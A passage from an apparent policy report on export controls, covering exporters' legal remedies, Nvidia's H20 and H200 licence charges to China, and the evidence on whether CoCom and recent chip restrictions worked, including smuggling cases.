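The Dutch government could agree that China should not have the machines and still object, on grounds of sovereignty, to a foreign legislature making that decision. The United States finds this hard to accept because one ally's lapse can undo restrictions that the others observe, as the Toshiba–Kongsberg sale of the 1980s showed. But the Netherlands has repeatedly tightened its rules after talks, and it might cooperate less readily on the next technology if the United States overrides it on this one.

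In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose consent the leaders needed, agreed on 3 December. Senator Ruben Gallego still thought the MATCH Act might slip to 2027 because it was too broad.

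The text that House Republicans published on 8 December included the act. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Reuters this version was softer than the original but would still ban the use of American technology in several advanced tools that companies can now export to China. A House vote was possible that week, and on 9 December Sjoerdsma left for Washington to argue against the act.

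## What a company can do when its exports are forbidden

A company that cannot get an export licence can sue, lobby or change what it sells. It has less leverage than the Dutch government, which could send a minister to Washington to argue about ASML's machines. Courts have seldom given exporters what they asked for, so most companies rely on lobbying and redesign.

### What the company keeps and what it loses

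American law recognises no general right to export. In *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), which concerned imported tea that had failed an official quality test, the Supreme Court said that "no individual has a vested right to trade with foreign nations". The government's power over foreign trade also covers exports. The defendants in *Curtiss-Wright* (1936) did not claim a general right to export.

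A company under an export restriction keeps its property and can still sell to anyone the rules allow, but it loses a market, possibly the one it designed the product for.

A company can go to court with four main complaints: that officials followed an unlawful procedure, had no legal power to act, owe it compensation, or imposed an unlawful charge. Publishers of software and technical files can also rely on free speech, as Bernstein and Junger did.

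### Why American courts seldom review a refusal

The U.S. Code exempts dual-use export decisions from nearly all the requirements of the Administrative Procedure Act, including court review under the Act. Most US agencies must publish a proposed rule, invite comments and defend the final version in court if somebody sues. A judge can cancel a decision that is arbitrary or has no adequate basis in the evidence.

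If BIS misreads a data sheet and wrongly classifies a camera as a controlled item, the manufacturer can appeal within the Commerce Department, but it cannot ask a judge to correct an ordinary mistake like this. *Judicial Review of Export Control Determinations* (Pinkert and Blanford, 2001) explains that courts could not review classifications or licence denials under the previous statute either. An exporter could sue to make the department decide a late application, but not to obtain a particular answer.

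Exporters facing a penalty have better access to the courts, but officials still keep much control. In 1990 the department accused Iran Air of re-exporting dual-use products to Iran without permission. An administrative law judge, who hears cases inside the agency, sided with the airline because officials had not proved that it knew of the violations. The Under Secretary rejected his reading of the law, but he refused to adopt hers, and after his third ruling she imposed penalties herself. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), the D.C. Circuit upheld her authority to overrule him on a question of law and accepted her view that a civil violation does not require knowledge.

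The following year, in *Moller-Butcher*, the same court held that it could decide whether an exporter was liable but not whether a twenty-year export ban was too severe. If a case reaches a judge, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Judicial review of agency action* lets officials submit classified evidence privately, so the company may never see it.

Pinkert and Blanford report that supporters of court review claimed it would make classifications more accurate and increase public confidence. The two lawyers noted that it might also cause delay and uncertainty, and make it harder for officials to adapt to changing security needs. They suggested a compromise in which an administrative law judge would review classifications under a lenient standard and make the final decision. Congress kept the exemption from court review when it rewrote the law in 2018.

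A case under a different law suggests what ordinary judicial review might change. In January 2021 the Defense Department put the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi on a list that barred Americans from investing in it. That list was not exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act, and in March a judge suspended the designation, finding that the department had relied on thin evidence, including an award to Xiaomi's founder and the company's plans to invest in 5G and AI. The department dropped Xiaomi from the list in May. A company on the Entity List usually cannot get a judge to examine the evidence that closely.

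### Secret decisions about the munitions list

The Arms Export Control Act separately bars courts from reviewing the government's designation of items as defence articles. Judge Richey relied on this rule when he refused to consider whether Karn's disk belonged on the munitions list.

The rule has limits in criminal cases. A jury convicted Doli Pulungan of trying to send American riflescopes to Indonesia without a licence. An official testified at his trial that the department had determined the scopes were on the munitions list, but the government did not disclose why. The Seventh Circuit overturned the conviction in *United States v. Pulungan* (2009), mainly because prosecutors had not proved that he knew he needed a licence. Judge Frank Easterbrook also objected to the undisclosed designation, calling it "the sort of tactic usually associated with totalitarian régimes". In his view, the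 bar on review protected the published list but did not oblige a court to accept an official's unexplained statement that a particular product was on it.

### Challenging the government's authority

Even where Congress has ruled out ordinary judicial review, American courts can hear constitutional claims and claims that officials plainly exceeded their powers. To win a claim that officials exceeded their powers, a company must usually show that they violated a clear and mandatory prohibition.

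Two companies failed this test at the D.C. Circuit in 2022. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile maker that the Commerce Department had put on the Entity List over alleged forced labour, argued that the 2018 Act did not allow listings for human rights abuses. FedEx argued that officials could not hold it liable for unknowingly carrying prohibited goods. The court found that neither had identified a sufficiently clear violation of the statute. Congress lets officials restrict exports for such broad purposes, including national security and foreign policy, that few decisions plainly fall outside them.

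In 1969 the Tokyo District Court ruled that Japan's trade ministry had unlawfully refused to let the organisers of a Japanese industrial exhibition in Beijing and Shanghai export some of the exhibits. The ministry had refused because of CoCom's restrictions. The court treated the freedom to export as part of the constitutional freedom to choose an occupation. The 1949 trade act allowed restrictions needed for the healthy development of trade and the economy, but the ministry had acted for strategic reasons, to comply with an understanding among governments.

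The organisers won the main legal argument, but the court denied them damages because it did not consider the officials negligent. Japan continued to follow CoCom, and in 1987, after the Toshiba scandal, its parliament amended the act to let officials restrict exports for the sake of international peace and security. An exporter could no longer rely on the 1969 argument that officials lacked this authority. A ruling that officials lack authority may protect companies only until the legislature grants it.

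Under the Import, Export and Customs Powers (Defence) Act of 1939, British exporters had little chance of persuading a court that a minister had used export controls for the wrong purpose, because the Act did not state what the controls were for. The Export Control Act 2002 lists the permitted purposes, gives Parliament a role in approving new controls and requires ministers to report each year. Courts can also review individual decisions under their ordinary rules. In 2019 the Court of Appeal found that ministers had acted unlawfully in licensing arms for Saudi Arabia without assessing whether its past air strikes in Yemen had broken humanitarian law. Campaigners brought that case, but a company refused a licence can use the same procedure. A successful claimant usually gets only a new decision, and in the Saudi case ministers resumed licensing in 2020.

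### Two failed prosecutions

Some exporters first get a chance to test the government's position when they are prosecuted. Matrix Churchill, an Iraqi-owned company in Coventry, sold Iraq machine tools that could make weapons parts. British customs prosecuted three of its executives for misleading officials about what the tools were for. At the trial in 1992, their lawyers argued that the government had known the tools' purpose all along. One of the defendants, Paul Henderson, had been passing information about Iraq to British intelligence. Ministers had signed certificates to keep official documents out of court, but the judge ordered many of the documents released. Alan Clark, a former trade minister, then admitted in court that the government's advice to exporters had been "economical with the actualité". The prosecution collapsed that November.

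Lord Justice Scott's subsequent inquiry criticised ministers for misleading Parliament about their policy on exports to Iraq and for continuing to use emergency powers in peacetime. Parliament had passed the 1939 Act for the war, but no government declared the emergency over, and in 1990 Parliament made the powers permanent. Anderson, in *The Ghost of Sir Richard Scott's Inquiry*, compares Scott's work with the Royal Commission of 1935–36, which had also criticised the government for lax control and recommended sweeping changes. Scott had more influence on the law, although the new statute took another six years.

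A dispute over a few words on Japan's control list led to one of the country's best-known wrongful prosecutions. Ohkawara Kakohki, a company in Yokohama, makes spray dryers, which turn liquids into powder for products such as food and medicines. Some can also dry dangerous bacteria, so Japan requires export licences for models that meet several technical tests. One is whether the user can sterilise or disinfect the inside without taking the machine apart.

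Tokyo police decided that the company's dryers met this test because their own heaters could kill some bacteria. In March 2020 they arrested the president, Masaaki Okawara, and two colleagues for exporting dryers to China without a licence. Employees told investigators that parts of the machine stayed too cool to kill the bacteria, but the police did not properly check this. One of the three men, Shizuo Aishima, developed stomach cancer in detention. Judges repeatedly refused him bail, and he died in February 2021. Prosecutors dropped the charges that July, shortly before the trial was due to begin.

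The company and the men's families sued, and in 2023 the Tokyo District Court awarded them about 162 million yen. In May 2025 the Tokyo High Court raised the award to about 166 million yen (over $1 million). It found that the police had interpreted the rule unreasonably and that the arrests and indictments were illegal. The national and Tokyo governments did not appeal.

These damages compensated the company and the families for an unlawful investigation and prosecution, so they did not establish that a company deserves payment when officials lawfully refuse a licence.

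### Why compensation claims usually fail

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. An exporter could argue that a product it can't sell is worth little, so the government has in effect taken it. Courts have usually rejected this argument in similar cases.

In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), traders challenged a ban on selling eagle feathers and objects made from them, including some acquired before the ban. The Supreme Court found no taking, because the owners could still keep their artefacts, give them away or charge people to see them. It would not order compensation merely because the ban prevented the most profitable use.

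The US government revoked a company's permits to import semi-automatic rifles from Yugoslavia, and in *Mitchell Arms v. United States* (1993) the Federal Circuit denied the company compensation. Because Mitchell Arms had always needed permission to import the rifles for the American market, its hope of selling them there was not a property right. The same reasoning applies to an exporter whose product already needs a licence. Contracts offer little more protection. In *Chang v. United States* (1988), the same court refused to compensate American engineers who lost well-paid jobs in Libya because of sanctions.

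When a company seeks compensation for an export ban, American courts weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. The company's best case against a ban would involve a product that was controlled only after it was built, leaving it with no lawful buyer and almost no value. Even then, officials could reply that any maker of advanced technology should expect export rules to change. The claim would be much stronger if the government seized the goods for its own use.

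Companies can protect themselves more reliably before they sign a contract. They can make delivery conditional on a licence, so that they do not owe the customer damages if the licence is refused. Some can also buy export insurance that covers the loss if their own government cancels a licence.

### Nvidia's letters

Nvidia's dealings with the US government since 2022 show how much an export restriction can cost a company and what officials may ask for in return for lifting it. On 26 August 2022, officials told Nvidia that it immediately needed licences to send A100 and H100 chips to China or Russia (WorldECR, *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to 'transition' operations out of China*, 2022). The company warned investors that it could lose up to $400 million in sales (McGregor, *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales will restrict China's*, 2022). The government published limits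 in October.

Nvidia responded with slower chips, but the second letter covered the last of these, the H20. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter before officials imposed the licence requirement on 9 April 2025, and could not ship another $2.5 billion worth (Nvidia 2025). It expected to lose a further $8 billion in sales the next quarter. It first estimated its charge for unusable stock and orders at up to $5.5 billion, but the final figure was $4.5 billion. Without that charge, its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, would have been 71.3 per cent instead of 61 per cent. Nvidia still made a profit of $18.8 billion that quarter, but a small company that had designed its only product for China might have gone bankrupt.

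In August 2025 the government granted licences for some H20 sales and expected 15 per cent of the revenue in return. AMD accepted similar terms for its MI308 chip. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, pointed out that the government had "not published a regulation codifying such requirement" (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia also warned investors that such a payment could lead to lawsuits and help competitors that did not have to pay. According to Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, the licences had brought in only about $60 million by early 2026. The government's 15 per cent share would have been about $9 million, far less than the $4.5 billion charge.

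In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a 25 per cent cut (Varona, 2025, *Trump To Let Nvidia Sell H200 Chips To China For 25% Cut*). The following month he turned this into a tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia's licence requires an inspection in the United States before they go to China, so Nvidia pays the 25 per cent when it imports them into the United States.

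Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by 24 February 2026, when an enforcement official testified to Congress. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* describes pressure from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, to speed up approvals. By May the bureau had cleared sales to more than ten Chinese companies, but MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026) notes that Beijing had not formally approved the imports. Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter ending 25 October.

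On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, said that Nvidia had stopped shipping these chips to China. She did not say why or whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). About 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Nvidia therefore needed the Chinese government's approval as well as an American licence to reopen the market.

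### Can the government charge for permission?

Two American laws could prevent the government from selling export licences. The Constitution's Export Clause forbids federal taxes and duties on goods exported from a state to a foreign country. The U.S. Code bans charging any fee in connection with an application for a dual-use export licence.

Under the Export Clause, the government may charge exporters for a service, but the amount must roughly match the cost of the service or how much of it they use. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge of 0.125 per cent of the value of exported cargo. It held that the charge was a tax because a cargo's value was a poor measure of how much the exporter used the harbour. The 15 per cent share of H20 revenue is 120 times that rate and has no apparent connection with the cost of processing a licence.

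In *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (2026), Dong, a lawyer at a group that litigates over the safety of technology, argues that both charges are illegal. She adds a third objection, that only Congress can create a tax. She also believes that the ban on fees is clear enough to overcome the exemption from ordinary court review, which would distinguish a new case from those of FedEx and Changji Esquel.

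The two arrangements have different legal weaknesses.

| | H20 (2025) | H200 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Charge | 15 per cent of revenue | 25 per cent tariff |
| Legal form | Expected payment, with no published rule | Import tariff |
| Route | Taiwan to China | Taiwan to China through the United States |
| Ban on licence fees | Strong objection, because the payment was a condition of the licence | Weaker objection, because customs collects the money separately |
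| Export Clause | Weaker objection, because the chips do not leave from an American state | Stronger objection, because they do |

The government defends the H200 charge as a tariff on imports. Trump based it on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets a president adjust imports that threaten national security. The Supreme Court read that power broadly in 1976, when it upheld President Ford's fees on imported oil. Dong replies that this tariff exempts chips for almost every domestic use, so it applies mainly to chips passing through the country on their way to China. Courts that look at the practical effect could well treat it as an export tax. The exemptions are also hard to reconcile with the government's national security argument, since a tariff meant to reduce American dependence on foreign chips would normally apply to chips that Americans use.

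Nvidia could probably show more easily than anyone that it had paid an unlawful charge, but it has little reason to sue. If it won, officials could refuse its next licence, and it would find that refusal very hard to challenge. Dong proposes other plaintiffs, including rival chipmakers, American customers facing shortages, AI companies that compete with the Chinese buyers, and states that collect less tax from Nvidia. Many of them would have to prove that the licences would not have been issued without the payments, which is harder while China is itself limiting the imports.

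No court is known to have ruled on either charge. Nvidia has stopped shipping, so a case might now be mainly about recovering money it has already paid. Refunds could lead to years of litigation. Law360's *CIT Can't Order Universal Tariff Refunds, Gov't Tells Fed. Circ* reports that, in a dispute over other unlawful tariffs, the government is appealing an order to repay every importer.

### Lobbying, redesign and moving the work

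Nvidia has gained more from lobbying than from the courts. The H200 decision followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November 2026. Software companies had similar success with encryption in the 1990s. A large company can offer officials jobs, investment and technical expertise, while a small manufacturer often depends on a trade association whose bigger members may want something else.

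A company can also redesign its product to fall below a published limit, as Nvidia did with the A800 and H20, though a new letter can then make the redesigned product unsellable. Foreign manufacturers can instead replace American parts, as Alcatel did with its ITAR-free satellites.

Moving the work abroad is harder for an American company, because the law can restrict its staff and technology as well as its goods. In 1999 the encryption company RSA Data Security set up an Australian subsidiary where local programmers developed strong encryption for foreign customers. They had to work without technical help from American colleagues, who would have needed a licence to give it. This would be much harder for a chipmaker, because its designs and engineers are usually in the United States and the foreign direct product rule can cover chips made elsewhere.

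Some companies sell a service when they cannot export the product behind it. James Lewis, writing for the Washington think tank CEPA, says the United States preferred firms to sell satellite images rather than satellites, because this gave it more control over access. Chinese companies have likewise rented AI chips in data centres outside China. Dong reports that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, has trained models on cloud services from the American company Oracle. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that new American rules of 16 November 2026 bar advanced chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rules could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in revenue the next year, although Kress expected demand elsewhere to make up for the loss.

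A company that obeys one government can get into trouble with another. In 2020 China approved an Nvidia takeover on several conditions, including that Chinese customers could buy a year's supply of its processors. Five years later, after the United States had restricted many of those processors, China's market regulator announced that Nvidia had broken the terms. The Congressional Research Service regards the announcement as an attempt to press the company for more advanced chips.

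### The price of disobedience

Ignoring a restriction is usually a company's worst option. For arms exports, the U.S. Code sets the maximum civil penalty at $1.2 million or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, before inflation adjustments. The rules for dual-use goods also allow penalties of twice the transaction's value. Officials can also issue a denial order, which bars a company from exporting and others from supplying it with American exports. In 2018 such an order forced the Chinese telecoms company ZTE to stop its main operations within weeks. ZTE paid $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow to have the order lifted.

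American companies have also paid large penalties. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, pleaded guilty in July 2025 to selling its tools to a Chinese military university on the Entity List. The Congressional Research Service puts Cadence's criminal and civil penalties at about $213 million, but the two agencies that imposed them credited part of each other's penalties, which reduced the amount due to about $140 million.

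A company that acts on its own reading of an export rule risks a large penalty, even if it does so in good faith. After the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to Huawei's suppliers in 2020, Seagate kept selling Huawei hard drives because it believed the rule did not cover them, although its two main competitors had stopped. Seagate sold about $1.1 billion worth and in 2023 agreed to pay a $300 million penalty.

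A company that thinks officials have misread the rules can ask for an advisory opinion, but the opinion does not bind the government. The company usually can't ask a judge to settle the question before it ships. If it exports anyway and officials impose a penalty, it can argue its case in court, but it risks its business if it loses.

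## What is known about whether export restrictions work

Officials restrict exports because they expect the rules to weaken a rival, and companies lose sales as a result. American judges rarely examine whether the rules have that effect. The evidence comes instead from leaked intelligence documents, government archives and economists who track companies after officials cut off their customers.

### Four meanings of success

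A restriction can work in four ways. It can prevent the target from getting an item, or an equivalent, from anyone. It can delay a rival in gaining a capability. It can make a rival spend more money, labour or energy on the same capability. And it can keep the restricting country further ahead than it would have been without the rule.

A country's technological lead also depends on how a restriction affects its own firms. Suppose a restriction delays a rival's next chips by two years, but lost sales leave domestic chipmakers with less money for research and slow them by six months. The lead grows by 18 months. If the lost sales slowed the domestic firms by three years instead, the lead would shrink by a year, even though the restriction had delayed the rival as planned.

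CoCom's members cared most about delaying their adversaries' access to technology and keeping their own technological lead. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) explains that NATO relied on better technology because it could not match the Warsaw Pact's numbers of troops and conventional weapons.

A restriction can meet one aim and miss another, as happened with Huawei's 5G equipment. After the United States restricted its suppliers, for a time Huawei could not get 7-nanometre chips for its base stations. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, it built the stations with older 28-nanometre chips instead. This probably put Huawei at a disadvantage by making the equipment bulkier and less efficient, but the company could still supply 5G networks, which American officials had wanted to prevent.

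### What the Soviet Union obtained despite CoCom

In 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel whom French intelligence code-named Farewell, began passing secrets to France. *The Farewell Dossier* (Weiss, 1995) recounts that he photographed about 4,000 documents on the Soviet effort to acquire Western technology. The US government's fullest published account of that effort is *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1985).

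The paper describes two programmes. In the first, weapons designers in 12 industries sent requests for specific Western documents and machines to the Military Industrial Commission, which oversaw arms production. The commission set a budget for each request and assigned it to the KGB, military intelligence or another agency. For example, it allotted more than 50,000 roubles for documents on the control system of the American space shuttle. In the second programme, the trade ministry and the intelligence services bought factory equipment in bulk, often through middlemen.

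In the early 1980s the commission issued more than 3,500 requests a year, and its collectors met about a third of them. The Pentagon took this as a sign that Western security measures, including export controls, had some effect. But the unmet requests stayed on the list. If every request had the same one-in-three chance of success each year, the share met within three years would be:

1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 70 per cent

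This is only an illustration, because some requests were much harder than others. It shows how a system that blocks most attempts in any one year may still only delay the buyer by a few years.

The Soviet Union also acquired more than 2,500 pieces of Western equipment for making microelectronics. The Pentagon attributed to this equipment most of the Soviet progress that cut the West's lead in the field from 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s to four to six years in 1985. Soviet engineers closely copied Intel's 8080A processor and kept the number in its name. Soviet officials estimated that documents on the American F-18 fighter saved them about five years in developing a radar.

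Export controls could not have stopped the Soviet Union from acquiring all the Western technology it collected. About 90 per cent of the roughly 100,000 documents it collected each year were unclassified, and many came from public databases. But about three-quarters of the acquisitions that Soviet officials valued most were probably export-controlled, classified or otherwise restricted. Western governments had mostly identified the right items to restrict but failed to prevent the Soviet Union from obtaining them.

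These figures may be unreliable. They rest partly on reports by Soviet managers, who had reason to exaggerate how much their acquisitions had saved. The Reagan administration, which published the figures, wanted tighter controls at the time.

### Did CoCom slow the Soviet military?

The economist Philip Hanson, who wrote a leading study of Soviet technology imports, concluded that CoCom was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power. Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's export control work, estimated in 1978 that the controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites both judgements but gives more weight to the Soviet economy's difficulty in using the technology it acquired.

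Much of the Soviet Union's technological lag might have existed even without CoCom. Soviet factory managers had to meet production quotas, and installing unfamiliar machinery could make them miss one. They were also reluctant to run imported plants without detailed help. At one chemical plant, they made the British supplier rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three anticlockwise turns. By the time Soviet engineers had copied a Western factory, Western companies had usually moved on to newer technology.

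Marks (2023) argues in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* that Cold War export controls, together with NATO, played the key role in the West's victory. He cites as evidence that Russia in 1989 looked to visitors like America in the early 1950s, but central planning could also have caused that lag. Marks acknowledges that the Soviet bloc had largely isolated itself from Western trade, which made the controls easier to enforce.

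### What the controls cost Western companies

In 1987 a National Academies panel published an estimate that American export controls had cost the economy $9.3 billion and reduced employment by 188,000 jobs in 1985. The consultant William Finan calculated it for the panel in *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls*. He started with analytic instruments, the only industry for which he had a direct measurement. American officials had first loosened and then tightened their interpretation of the shared CoCom rules on these instruments, and the effect on trade suggested that strict American licensing reduced exports by 7 to 12 per cent.

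Finan took 10 per cent as his figure and applied it to all American exports that went to other CoCom countries under individual licences. He adjusted the rate for other Western destinations. He assumed that sales under bulk licences, which cover many shipments, suffered half as much, and that sales needing no application suffered a tenth as much. This gave $5.9 billion in lost sales to Western countries. He added $1.4 billion in lost sales to the Soviet bloc and $2 billion for paperwork, refused licences, reduced research and lost profits. To estimate jobs, he multiplied the lost exports by a standard ratio:

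$7.3 billion × 25,800 jobs per billion ≈ 188,000 jobs

Finan called the result an order-of-magnitude estimate, and its largest part depends on one industry being typical. The total also counts some money twice, because it adds lost profits to the lost sales that would have produced them. The jobs figure does not account for workers who found other jobs. On the other hand, Finan left out small firms that gave up exporting and foreign manufacturers that stopped using American parts. The Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* reported that the panel already saw European buyers turning to other suppliers.

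Most of the $9.3 billion cost came from the United States having stricter controls than its allies, so the figure does not measure the cost of CoCom as a whole. Finan also did not estimate the value of the security that the controls provided. Lichenstein (1987), in *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest*, defended the controls on security grounds, stressing how much the military balance in Europe depended on superior Western weapons.

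Finan's breakdown is more useful than his total. About 97 per cent of licensed trade by value went to Western countries, and about 94 per cent consisted of goods below the highest level of military importance. Most of the sales American companies lost were therefore of fairly ordinary products to friendly customers. This is a good argument for shorter control lists, but Soviet middlemen often bought through friendly countries, which weakens it.

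British companies had similar complaints. *Swimming with the coelacanth* (2024), a history based on British government archives, describes how the computer maker ICL hoped in 1969 for orders worth £50 million to £100 million from Eastern Europe. It wanted the Soviet Union to base a new family of computers on its designs instead of IBM's. In 1970 the United States vetoed ICL's sale of two computers to a Soviet physics institute, which it could do because they contained American components. Prime Minister Edward Heath appealed to President Nixon, who eventually agreed to the sale, but Britain had to support tight controls on computers in CoCom's next review. By the time of the Pentagon's 1985 paper, the Soviet Union was building copies of the IBM 370.

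The United States also stopped the electronics company Ferranti from building a chip factory in Poland. Ferranti warned that it might have to abandon microelectronics, with the loss of 1,500 jobs in Lancashire. Companies often make such warnings when they lobby, so the figure does not measure the restriction's actual effect.

Christopher Ewart-Biggs, a British diplomat in Paris, thought that CoCom was only making Soviet military power "marginally more expensive". Britain wanted to sell more to the Soviet bloc, but his colleagues still preferred to keep CoCom because they feared that without it, competitors would sell with fewer scruples than British firms.

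### American suppliers since 2010

The best evidence on recent restrictions comes from *Securing Technological Leadership?* (2024, revised 2025), a study by Crosignani, Han and colleagues for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They used a commercial database to find the American suppliers of 732 Chinese companies and institutions that the Commerce Department had placed on the Entity List or two related lists.

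For most outcomes, they compared these suppliers with American firms of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customers. For share prices, they compared each supplier's returns with the returns a standard financial model predicted.

| Outcome | Sample | Change after a customer was listed |
|---|---|---|
| Share price over 20 days | 156 suppliers and 250 listings, 2010–2022 | Down 2.5 per cent |
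| Revenue | 655 firms, 126 of them affected, 2007–2022 | Down 8.6 per cent |
| Operating profit | Same firms | Down by a quarter of the affected firms' average |
| Employees | Same firms | Down 6.6 per cent |
| Capital spending | Same firms | No significant change |
| Bank lending | 331 firms, 71 of them affected, 2012–2023 | Smaller term loans, higher interest margins, shorter terms |

The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and the 156 suppliers together lost about $130 billion. Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli later found that American mutual funds with more money in these suppliers had lower and more volatile returns.

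The suppliers stopped selling to the listed customers, as the rules intended. They also became 50 to 75 per cent more likely to end relationships with other Chinese customers, perhaps because they feared that those customers would resell the goods or be listed themselves. Over the next three years, they did not make up for these losses with new customers in the United States or allied countries.

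The $130 billion is a change in what investors thought the companies were worth, not lost output, so it is not comparable with Finan's yearly figure. The revenue and jobs estimates may also be biased. Crosignani and colleagues left out 17 suppliers whose share prices had reacted more strongly to a later listing of the same customer than to the first, which could make the average effect look larger. They report similar but less precise results with those firms included. Their data also end too early to show much of the effect of the October 2022 limits on AI chips, which apply to China as a whole.

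The study supports the claim that restrictions hurt the firms whose technology they are meant to protect. It is weaker evidence that those firms will innovate less, since they did not significantly cut investment in plant and equipment. In 1987, the National Academies panel warned in *Balancing the National Interest* that lower revenue might mean less investment and less innovation.

### How Chinese companies responded

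Crosignani and colleagues also compared the listed Chinese companies with Chinese firms that were not on the lists. The listed companies lost American suppliers but formed new relationships with Chinese ones, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. The researchers then looked at 6,372 firms outside the United States that supplied Chinese companies. Revenue rose at the about 600 firms that sold to listed companies relative to the others, most clearly at firms in countries allied with the United States.

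A count of suppliers does not measure the quality of what they supply. A Chinese company that replaces an American toolmaker with a local one has the same number of suppliers, but it may get a slower or less reliable machine. The results therefore show that the targets adapted, but not how much capability they lost.

Researchers have used patents to look more directly at innovation. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares applications in the fields that American policy restricted with applications in other fields, before and after the restrictions. American applications to China's patent office in the restricted fields fell by 12 to 40 per cent relative to the other fields. Applications there by Chinese inventors and by other foreigners did not fall significantly. Chinese companies filed fewer patents abroad, however, possibly because losing the American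 market gave them less reason to develop products for it.

Companies usually seek patents where they expect to sell, so some of the decline in American companies' patenting probably reflects lost business in China. The decline does not prove that these companies invented less, or that less of their knowledge reached Chinese engineers.

*The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) examines how much Chinese inventors draw on American science. It links 6.4 million Chinese patents to 38 million scientific papers through 2.3 million shared technical phrases, and traces the phrases to the countries where the papers' authors worked. If Chinese inventors now depend less on American research, cutting them off from it would harm them less. But a long trend towards self-reliance is not enough to establish what export restrictions contributed, because China was training more scientists and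 spending more on research throughout the period.

Restrictions may also have encouraged Chinese research. Crosignani and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Han, Jiang and Mei, which found that American controls had increased Chinese innovation that relied less on American technology. Their finding is consistent with the patent results, since companies can do more research at home while seeking fewer patents abroad.

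### Smuggling and third countries

In a 1985 paper, the Pentagon identified more than 300 firms in over 30 countries that had diverted Western technology to the Soviet Union. Richard Mueller, a West German trader, once had more than 75 companies in six countries. In 1983 he tried to send the Soviet Union seven American VAX computers, which Soviet engineers could have used to design chips. His front companies in South Africa and West Germany bought them, but Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the equipment on the way.

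Traders have used similar methods to get AI chips to China. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied to server suppliers about who would receive the equipment. The servers had gone to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips. The case involved about $390 million. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips.

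CNAS researchers put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a central estimate of 140,000. *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites journalists who traced $1 billion in smuggled Nvidia chips in 2025. At an assumed price of $40,000 each, that would be 25,000 chips, about 12 times as many as DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Smuggling on this scale could supply a few leading laboratories, but not the whole Chinese industry.

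Restrictions on named buyers are especially easy to evade when the product is common. The Chinese academy that designs nuclear weapons has obtained Intel and Nvidia chips of types sold on Taobao, an ordinary shopping site. American officials have said a buyer can set up a shell company in days, while investigators may need years to expose it.

In October 2023 the United States extended its licence requirements for advanced chips to 43 more countries, after some that had imported few chips began buying many more. Trade figures like these can point investigators to a smuggling route, but they cannot prove that one exists, because a country's chip imports also rise when somebody builds a data centre there.

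Much of the leakage is legal. Chinese companies have stockpiled chips before new rules took effect and rented computing power abroad. The United States also gave TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix waivers to keep equipping their factories in China.

### Why the effects are hard to measure

To measure what a restriction achieved, researchers would need to know what would have happened without it. They cannot compare the Soviet Union or China with an otherwise identical country that could buy freely, because none exists.

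Comparing listed Chinese firms with unlisted ones helps measure the effect of restrictions, but it could understate the total effect. American suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list, so the unlisted firms had probably lost suppliers too.

Officials also tend to choose targets that are already advancing. Suppose they restrict a company whose revenue has been growing by 30 per cent a year. Its growth falls to 20 per cent, while similar unrestricted companies grow by 10 per cent. Someone who compared the companies only in the year after the restriction would conclude that it did no harm, or even helped, when it may have reduced the company's growth by 10 percentage points.

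The effects of a new rule can be hard to separate from those of other events at the same time. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) counts how often programmers copied software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in the weeks around four American policy changes between August 2022 and December 2024. It compares projects related to large language models with all other projects. But OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the chip limits of October 2022, and interest in language models would have risen sharply without any change in export law. The comparison with other projects cannot remove that effect, because ChatGPT did not increase interest in them as much.

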